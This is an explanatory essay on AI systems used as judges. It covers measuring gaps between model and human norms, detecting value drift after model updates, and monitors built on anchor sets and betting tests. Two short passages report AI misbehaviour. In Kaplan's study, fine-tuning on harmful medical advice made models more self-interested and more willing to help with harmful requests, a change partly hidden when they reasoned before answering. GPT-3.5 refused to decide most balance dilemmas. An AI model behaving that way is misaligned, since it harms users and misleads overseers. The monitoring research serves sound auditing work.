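These critics are right that a consistent answer isn't necessarily objective. A court judge could still learn something from a model, for example that a phrase has a second meaning neither side had noticed. But an auditor can't treat one language model as a neutral authority on whether another has followed the law.

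### Measuring the mismatch first

Engel and colleagues propose a two-step procedure. An institution first measures how far a model's norms differ from people's. If the gap is large, the institution then tries to realign the model by stating the norm that the legislature or another legitimate body has chosen.

Three OpenAI models answered 41 moral dilemmas about sacrificing a few people to save more. Without further instructions, they chose the sacrifice in 64% of cases on average, compared with 52% for people. GPT-4 almost always chose to kill a healthy patient so that five others could have the organs. The models also underestimated how often people would refuse. That error doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models chose the sacrifice more often than they predicted people would.

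In the second step, Engel and colleagues gave the models one of three principles. The percentages below show how often each model chose the sacrifice.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Never weigh lives against each other | 70% | 13% |
| Balance human dignity against lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 barely responded to the ban on weighing lives. The newer o3-mini obeyed it, but neither model responded to the request for balance as intended. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, refused to decide in 80% of cases when asked to strike a balance. Katz and Zamir's models likewise followed either law or justice and had trouble combining them.

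Whether the realignment of o3-mini succeeded depends on the reference it is compared with. The instruction not to weigh lives, which was inspired by a German constitutional principle, moved the model from 24 percentage points above the human figure to 39 points below. This put it further from human judgment but closer to the principle. An auditor who had named only human judgment as the reference would have reported a failure.

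All three models are now old, and Engel and colleagues didn't give them examples or further training. GPT-5.4 followed numerical cost ratios closely in the triage study, so an institution may get better results by stating a balance in numbers than by asking for "balance". It could also give the model conflict cases that it has already decided. Either way, someone at the institution has to choose the tradeoff, which many institutions have so far left to individual staff.

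### One policy in place of many

An AI judge that passed all these tests would still differ from the human judges it replaced, because it would apply one policy everywhere. Two defendants with identical cases would no longer get different sentences because they were in different courtrooms.

*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026) takes this advantage to its logical conclusion by imagining a new nation where an AI system called Judge.AI decides cases. It argues that anyone who wants courts to follow the ordinary meaning of the law's text should welcome such a system, because predictability is the only real goal of that approach. It also argues that such a person has already ruled out objections about justice, because those are moral arguments. Someone who cares whether the results are just can accept the whole argument and still refuse to live in that nation.

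Current models are not predictable enough to support this argument. Katz and Zamir did find far less noise in models' decisions than in people's. Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* describes experiments with the same result, but the models also reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a situation. Two similar cases could therefore get different results because of how a lawyer worded them. Awards can vary even more. In Liu's employment discrimination case, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million when only the employer's prestige changed.

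The single policy also depends on which model the institution buys. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a study of 158,388 decisions by five models. The researchers asked the models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if the other party would get full compensation. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both were highly consistent, so a country that used either one would get uniform advice about contracts.

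Uniformity also weakens appeals. Suppose each court judge gets a fifth of hard cases wrong, and their errors are independent. If a panel of three decides each case afresh by majority vote, the probability that it gets the case wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The appeal therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. If the same AI judge hears both the case and the appeal, it will tend to repeat its mistakes, and the error rate stays near 20%. Real court judges share training and prejudices, so their errors aren't fully independent and an appeal helps less than this calculation suggests. Conferences have a similar problem when their AI reviewers share mistakes.

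An institution could send appeals to a different model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would certainly disagree about contracts often enough, but their disagreement wouldn't show which of them was right. Appeals to people would also preserve a public argument about close cases. Posner said in the lecture that when a case could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A dissenting opinion can persuade a later court or legislature, which has fewer arguments to consider if every court gives the same answer for the same reasons.

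Auditors would also lose evidence. If one AI judge with one cutoff had decided every bail case in New York, Kleinberg and colleagues would have had no lenient court judges to compare with strict ones. A lender that replaces its loan officers with an AI judge can still approve a small random sample of applicants just above the cutoff, including people like the carpenter, and record who repays. This would show how more lenient decisions turn out.

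## Detecting a change in values over time

The carpenter's bank grants 74% of loan applications in January and 66% in June. Its dashboard shows the fall but not the cause, and the bank needs to know whether it now weighs defaults against lost customers differently.

### Four causes of the same fall

Value drift is a change over time in the tradeoffs behind an institution's decisions. Four kinds of event could produce the bank's figures, and not all of them count as value drift.

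| Event | Example | Is it value drift? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge replaces people | The bank's loan officers left in March | Yes, if the AI judge makes different tradeoffs |
| The provider updates the model | A new version takes over in April | Yes, if the tradeoffs change, but not if the new version only reads files better or worse |
| Someone changes the instruction | A manager adds "be careful with irregular incomes" | Yes, if it changes the tradeoffs, even if the bank intended this |
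| The stream of cases changes | A factory closes, and more applicants are likely to default | No |

If only the applicants have changed, the bank's cutoff is the same, but more applicants are above it. The bank can check for this by having the judge it uses in June decide January's files again. If the decisions match the old ones apart from random variation, the applicants have changed. If they don't match, the judge has changed, and the bank has to find out how. It can test whether a new instruction caused the change by running the old wording on the current model. Testing whether a model update caused it is harder, because the provider may have withdrawn the old version.

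### Updates under an unchanged name

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same factorial audit in September 2025 and September 2026. Language models read a pitch for a language-learning startup and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. In every run of every model, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more money than founders from less prestigious universities.

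By 2026, providers had retired two of the four original models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, but its premium for an elite university had shrunk by about a fifth. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so their wording can't explain the change. The cause is unclear, partly because the 2025 records don't show which model actually answered.

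The premium for graduates of elite universities could reflect a prediction that they succeed more often, so a smaller premium isn't necessarily value drift. Even so, the 2025 figures no longer describe the model, and New York City lets employers rely on a hiring audit for a year. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes, in documents they can edit at any time.

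Even a fixed model can behave differently if the provider changes how it runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a model that its developer documents as a fixed snapshot. One part of the model's bias halved while a related part stayed the same. At the lowest reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June but before none of them later.

Newer versions can also be much stricter or more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 133 points less than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 125 points more than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its students' scores drop sharply even if they wrote as well as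 before.

Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring 20 fixed essays under both versions would usually catch four of the five shifts. Catching the smallest, a shift of 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five cases, so a change in the agreement score can suggest that something has shifted, but it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or by how much.

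### Priorities inherited from a base model

An organisation can also change an AI judge's priorities by rebuilding it on a different model, even if it uses the same training labels. The best evidence comes from *reward models*, AI systems that score answers so that developers can train a language model to write better ones. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model, the *base model*, on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The resulting judge is supposed to represent people's preferences.

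Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with each other, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words.

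These reward models came from several developers, who may have used different data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs, with one model built on Llama and the other on Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Using more data shrank the gap, and with roughly 100,000 comparisons it became much smaller. However, a pair that other researchers had trained by a different method still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

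A question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the difference. But ranking single words is very different from deciding a loan application. Llama and Gemma also come from different companies, so replacing one with the other is a bigger change than most updates. A bank that changes its base model has good reason to repeat its audit, but it can't predict from these results in which direction its loan decisions will shift.

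### Li's anchor-set monitor

A bank could rescore old files after every update it hears about, but to catch unannounced changes, it has to keep checking. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a monitor for companies that use an AI judge to score an AI product's output. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. For the bank, the equivalent of the product, which Li calls "the system", is the stream of applications.

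The monitor uses an *anchor set*, a set of cases with human labels that the company puts aside before monitoring begins. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen case from this set. The cases and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores has to come from the judge.

For each rescored anchor, the monitor calculates a gap:

gap = (y − h + 1) / 2

Here y is the judge's new score and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means the two match, and a lower gap means the judge is harsher than the human labelers were. The baseline, q, is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that has always been generous has a higher baseline, so the monitor reacts only to departures from that baseline. Subtracting the human label also reduces noise, because a run of weak anchors is less likely to look like a stricter judge.

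Li then treats the evidence as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each rescored anchor multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(q − gap)

The bet size, λ, can depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the gap equals q on average, so the bet is fair. If the judge has become stricter, the gap tends to be below q and the gambler's money grows. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient.

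A judge may score several qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness, which Li calls rubrics. With R rubrics there are 2R gamblers, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches

2R / α

where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. With five rubrics and α = 0.05, the threshold is 10 / 0.05 = 200. Under a result known as Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. For ten gamblers, the chances add up to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone looks at the results.

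Suppose the judge becomes stricter on one rubric, so that the gap falls by 0.03 on average. That is a drop of 0.06 in the judge's own scores. With a bet size of 1 and no noise, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.03, and the number of anchors needed to reach the threshold is

ln 200 / ln 1.03 ≈ 180

If the judge rescores one anchor after every five new cases, the alarm comes after about 900 new cases, or 180 anchors. Noise in the gaps delays the alarm, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves the gambler with 1% less money than before. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1, the alarm comes after about 215 anchors.

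A more familiar approach is to run an ordinary significance test after every new anchor. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one. In Li's experiments, repeated tests raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. Li's monitor, with α set at 0.1, raised false alarms in 2 of 60 runs.

### Blaming the judge or the system

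The anchors show whether the judge has changed, but the company also wants to know whether its product has got worse. Li therefore runs a similar betting process on the new cases, which raises a main alarm when their scores fall. A stricter judge can also set off this alarm, sometimes before there are enough anchors to show that the judge has changed, so the monitor waits for a set number of cases, called the *guard window*, before it attributes the fall to the product.

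| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither | No change |
| Anchor alarm alone, before the main alarm, or within the guard window after it | The judge |
| Main alarm, with no anchor alarm by the end of the guard window | The system |

If both alarms go off close together, the verdict is always that the judge has changed, because nobody can trust scores from a changed judge. The product may also have become worse, but the company won't know until it recalibrates the judge.

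Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 answers from AI assistants, with a change after the 300th. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor caught the change in 60 of 60 runs, typically after about 500 more answers. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 answers, it caught the change in 4 of 60 runs.

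The new version was mostly more lenient, and the main alarm responds only to falling scores, so the monitor was unlikely to mistakenly attribute the change to the system. For a harder test, Li made the judge stricter by instructing it to choose the lower score when in doubt. With a guard window of 300 answers, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other ten. With a window of 50, it made that error in 29 runs.

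In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, and a verdict of "judge" counted as correct even though it didn't mention the decline in the product. When only the product had become worse, the monitor detected the decline in 41 of 60 runs.

An anchor alarm would give the bank a reason to investigate, but it would not prove value drift. The scores could have shifted because the new version treats defaults as more serious or because it misreads bank statements.

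### Changes that cancel in the average

A judge can also become stricter on some anchors and more lenient on others while its average stays the same. Suppose a new version scores applicants with irregular incomes 0.1 lower and applicants with old missed payments 0.1 higher. If the anchor set has equal numbers of each, the average gap doesn't change. The gambler who bets on strictness gains 5% on one kind of file and loses 5% on the other. Since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, the gambler loses 0.25% of the money with each pair of files, and the bank gets no warning that applicants with irregular incomes now find it harder to borrow.

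A judge's average score can barely change even when many of its individual scores do. In Li's data, the average correctness score moved by only 0.008 after the version change, but the two versions scored 30% of the answers differently. Some of those differences are probably noise.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a clearer case by comparing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as judges of machine learning research proposals. Across 220 proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.11 standard deviations on average, which could be due to chance. But it was stricter by 0.80 on the proposals human reviewers rated weakest and more lenient by 0.43 on those they rated strongest. Of the proposals Gemma 3 scored in the top 30%, 39% were not in Gemma 4's top 30%.

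Gemma 4 was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, so much of this change may come from greater competence. A monitor that tracks only the average would miss the change, whatever its cause.

After another update in the same study, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Zhang and Yang recommend using about 200 test calls to check for three problems before adopting a new version. If the scores have bunched together, the organisation shouldn't use the new version. If the ranking has changed by more than it does when one version scores the same cases twice, the organisation should rescore its cases or keep the old version. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, it can recalibrate them.

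Including conflict cases in the anchor set should make cancelling changes easier to catch. This is an inference from how Li's monitor works, and Li hasn't tested it. The bank would put files with irregular incomes and clean records in one group, and files with steady incomes and missed payments in another. It would then run separate bets on each group. If the AI judge gives a single overall score, two groups and two directions make four gamblers, and the threshold is 4 / 0.05 = 80. In the example above, the gap moves by 0.05 in each group, so without noise the alarm would come after

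ln 80 / ln 1.05 ≈ 90

anchors from one of the groups. Each extra group raises the threshold and leaves fewer anchors per group, which is why Li pooled them. The bank should also keep a sample of ordinary files, because a set full of conflict cases exaggerates the effect on everyday lending. Gemma 4 looked almost three times as strict on Zhang and Yang's specially chosen anchors as on the other proposals.

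The bank could also repeat its factorial audit after each update and refit the criterion weights, which should reveal changes that the groups don't cover. This is also an inference, though Facchini's study nearly demonstrates it. The elite-university premium is a fitted effect of one feature, and repeating the audit showed that it had shrunk. In one successor model, the university had more effect on whether the founder received money than on how much. A comparison of average amounts alone could have missed this.

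Fitted weights vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the bank needs to know how much variation to expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this by comparing two independent samples from the same model. An update counts as a change only if it produces a larger difference than that. The bank would have to collect samples from the old version before the update, since it may lose access to that version.

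Kaplan also found that drift can be confined to a few traits. After training on harmful medical advice, models became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but a single score across all traits would not have shown this. In one model, most of the change was not visible when the model reasoned before answering, but it appeared when Kaplan switched the reasoning off. The bank should therefore test its AI judge with the same reasoning setting it uses for real applications.

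### Weekly labels and repaired instructions

An organisation needs fresh labels to find out whether new kinds of cases have appeared or people's standards have changed, because frozen labels can't show either. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects fresh labels for an AI judge that checks short texts explaining why a viewer might like a film or show. Each week, at least three people review each of about 300 texts, with extra weight on newer titles, and the majority decides the correct label.

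Netflix then compares both the AI judge and the individual reviewers with the majority. It raises an alert if

the AI judge's score < the reviewers' average − 2 × their standard deviation

Suppose three reviewers match the majority on 96%, 90% and 84% of the texts. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 6 points, so the AI judge must reach at least 78%. If the reviewers instead match the majority on 95%, 80% and 65%, the AI judge needs only 50%.

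This rule is meant to avoid penalising the AI judge for cases that people also find difficult. But people disagree most when they weigh criteria differently, so it is most lenient in the cases that reveal the most about values.

During a five-week test, Netflix's AI judge never set off an alert. The reviewers still noticed problems that the scores did not reflect, such as comparisons between stand-up comedians from very different cultures. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the human reviewers and the AI judge. Agreement between them could stay high even though the standard has changed. To detect such a change, Netflix could ask reviewers to relabel some old texts without seeing the earlier labels.

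After an alert, Netflix would have another model rewrite the AI judge's instruction, and a person would approve the new version before it took effect. No alert occurred, so Netflix hasn't tried this repair on a live system. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process on recorded conversations with shopping chatbots. An AI judge rated the chatbots' behaviour, and another program periodically revised the judge's instruction using human ratings of earlier conversations. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations but kept the same judging model.

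In one setup, the revised instructions had cut the AI judge's error to 58% below the original instruction's. Immediately after the mix changed, the error was 12% above the original instruction's, and further revisions brought it to 25% below. In all 12 setups, the revised instructions ended with lower error than the original, but in most the advantage was smaller than before the change. Human ratings were available immediately for every conversation, which is rarely true in practice.

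Kleinkop and colleagues call this loss of agreement "judge drift", but it isn't value drift, because the judge would still rate any given conversation as before. The repair, however, could cause value drift. If few of the new cases involve a conflict between criteria, a rewritten instruction could improve agreement while changing how the judge resolves such conflicts. An organisation should therefore rescore its anchor set after every repair.

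### Running the AI judge beside people

When an AI judge replaces staff, the safest time to compare its decisions with theirs is before they leave, because nobody can ask them afterwards how they would have decided later applications. Engineers already make this kind of comparison when they replace one automated system with another. They run the new system in *shadow mode*, where it records what it would have done while the old one stays in control (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that 40% of the faults it detected in upgrades to AI components appeared only in shadow mode and not in earlier isolated tests. That study didn't involve human decision-makers, so the figure could be quite different when an AI judge replaces loan officers.

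The bank could have its AI judge record a decision on every application for several months while the loan officers continue to decide. Both would see the same files, so a change in the applicants couldn't explain a difference between their decisions. The officers shouldn't see the AI judge's decisions, because recommendations can influence people, as Albright found with court judges. Some files should go to two officers, so the bank knows how often its officers disagree with each other.

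Parallel running also reduces the problem of selective labels. When the officers approve someone the AI judge would refuse, such as the carpenter, the bank will see whether that person repays the loan.

Conflict cases may be too rare for a short trial. If they make up 2% of applications, the bank needs 10,000 applications to collect 200 of them. It can save time by giving officers and the AI judge old or made-up conflict cases. After the officers have left, their decisions on those cases can serve as the labels for the anchor set.
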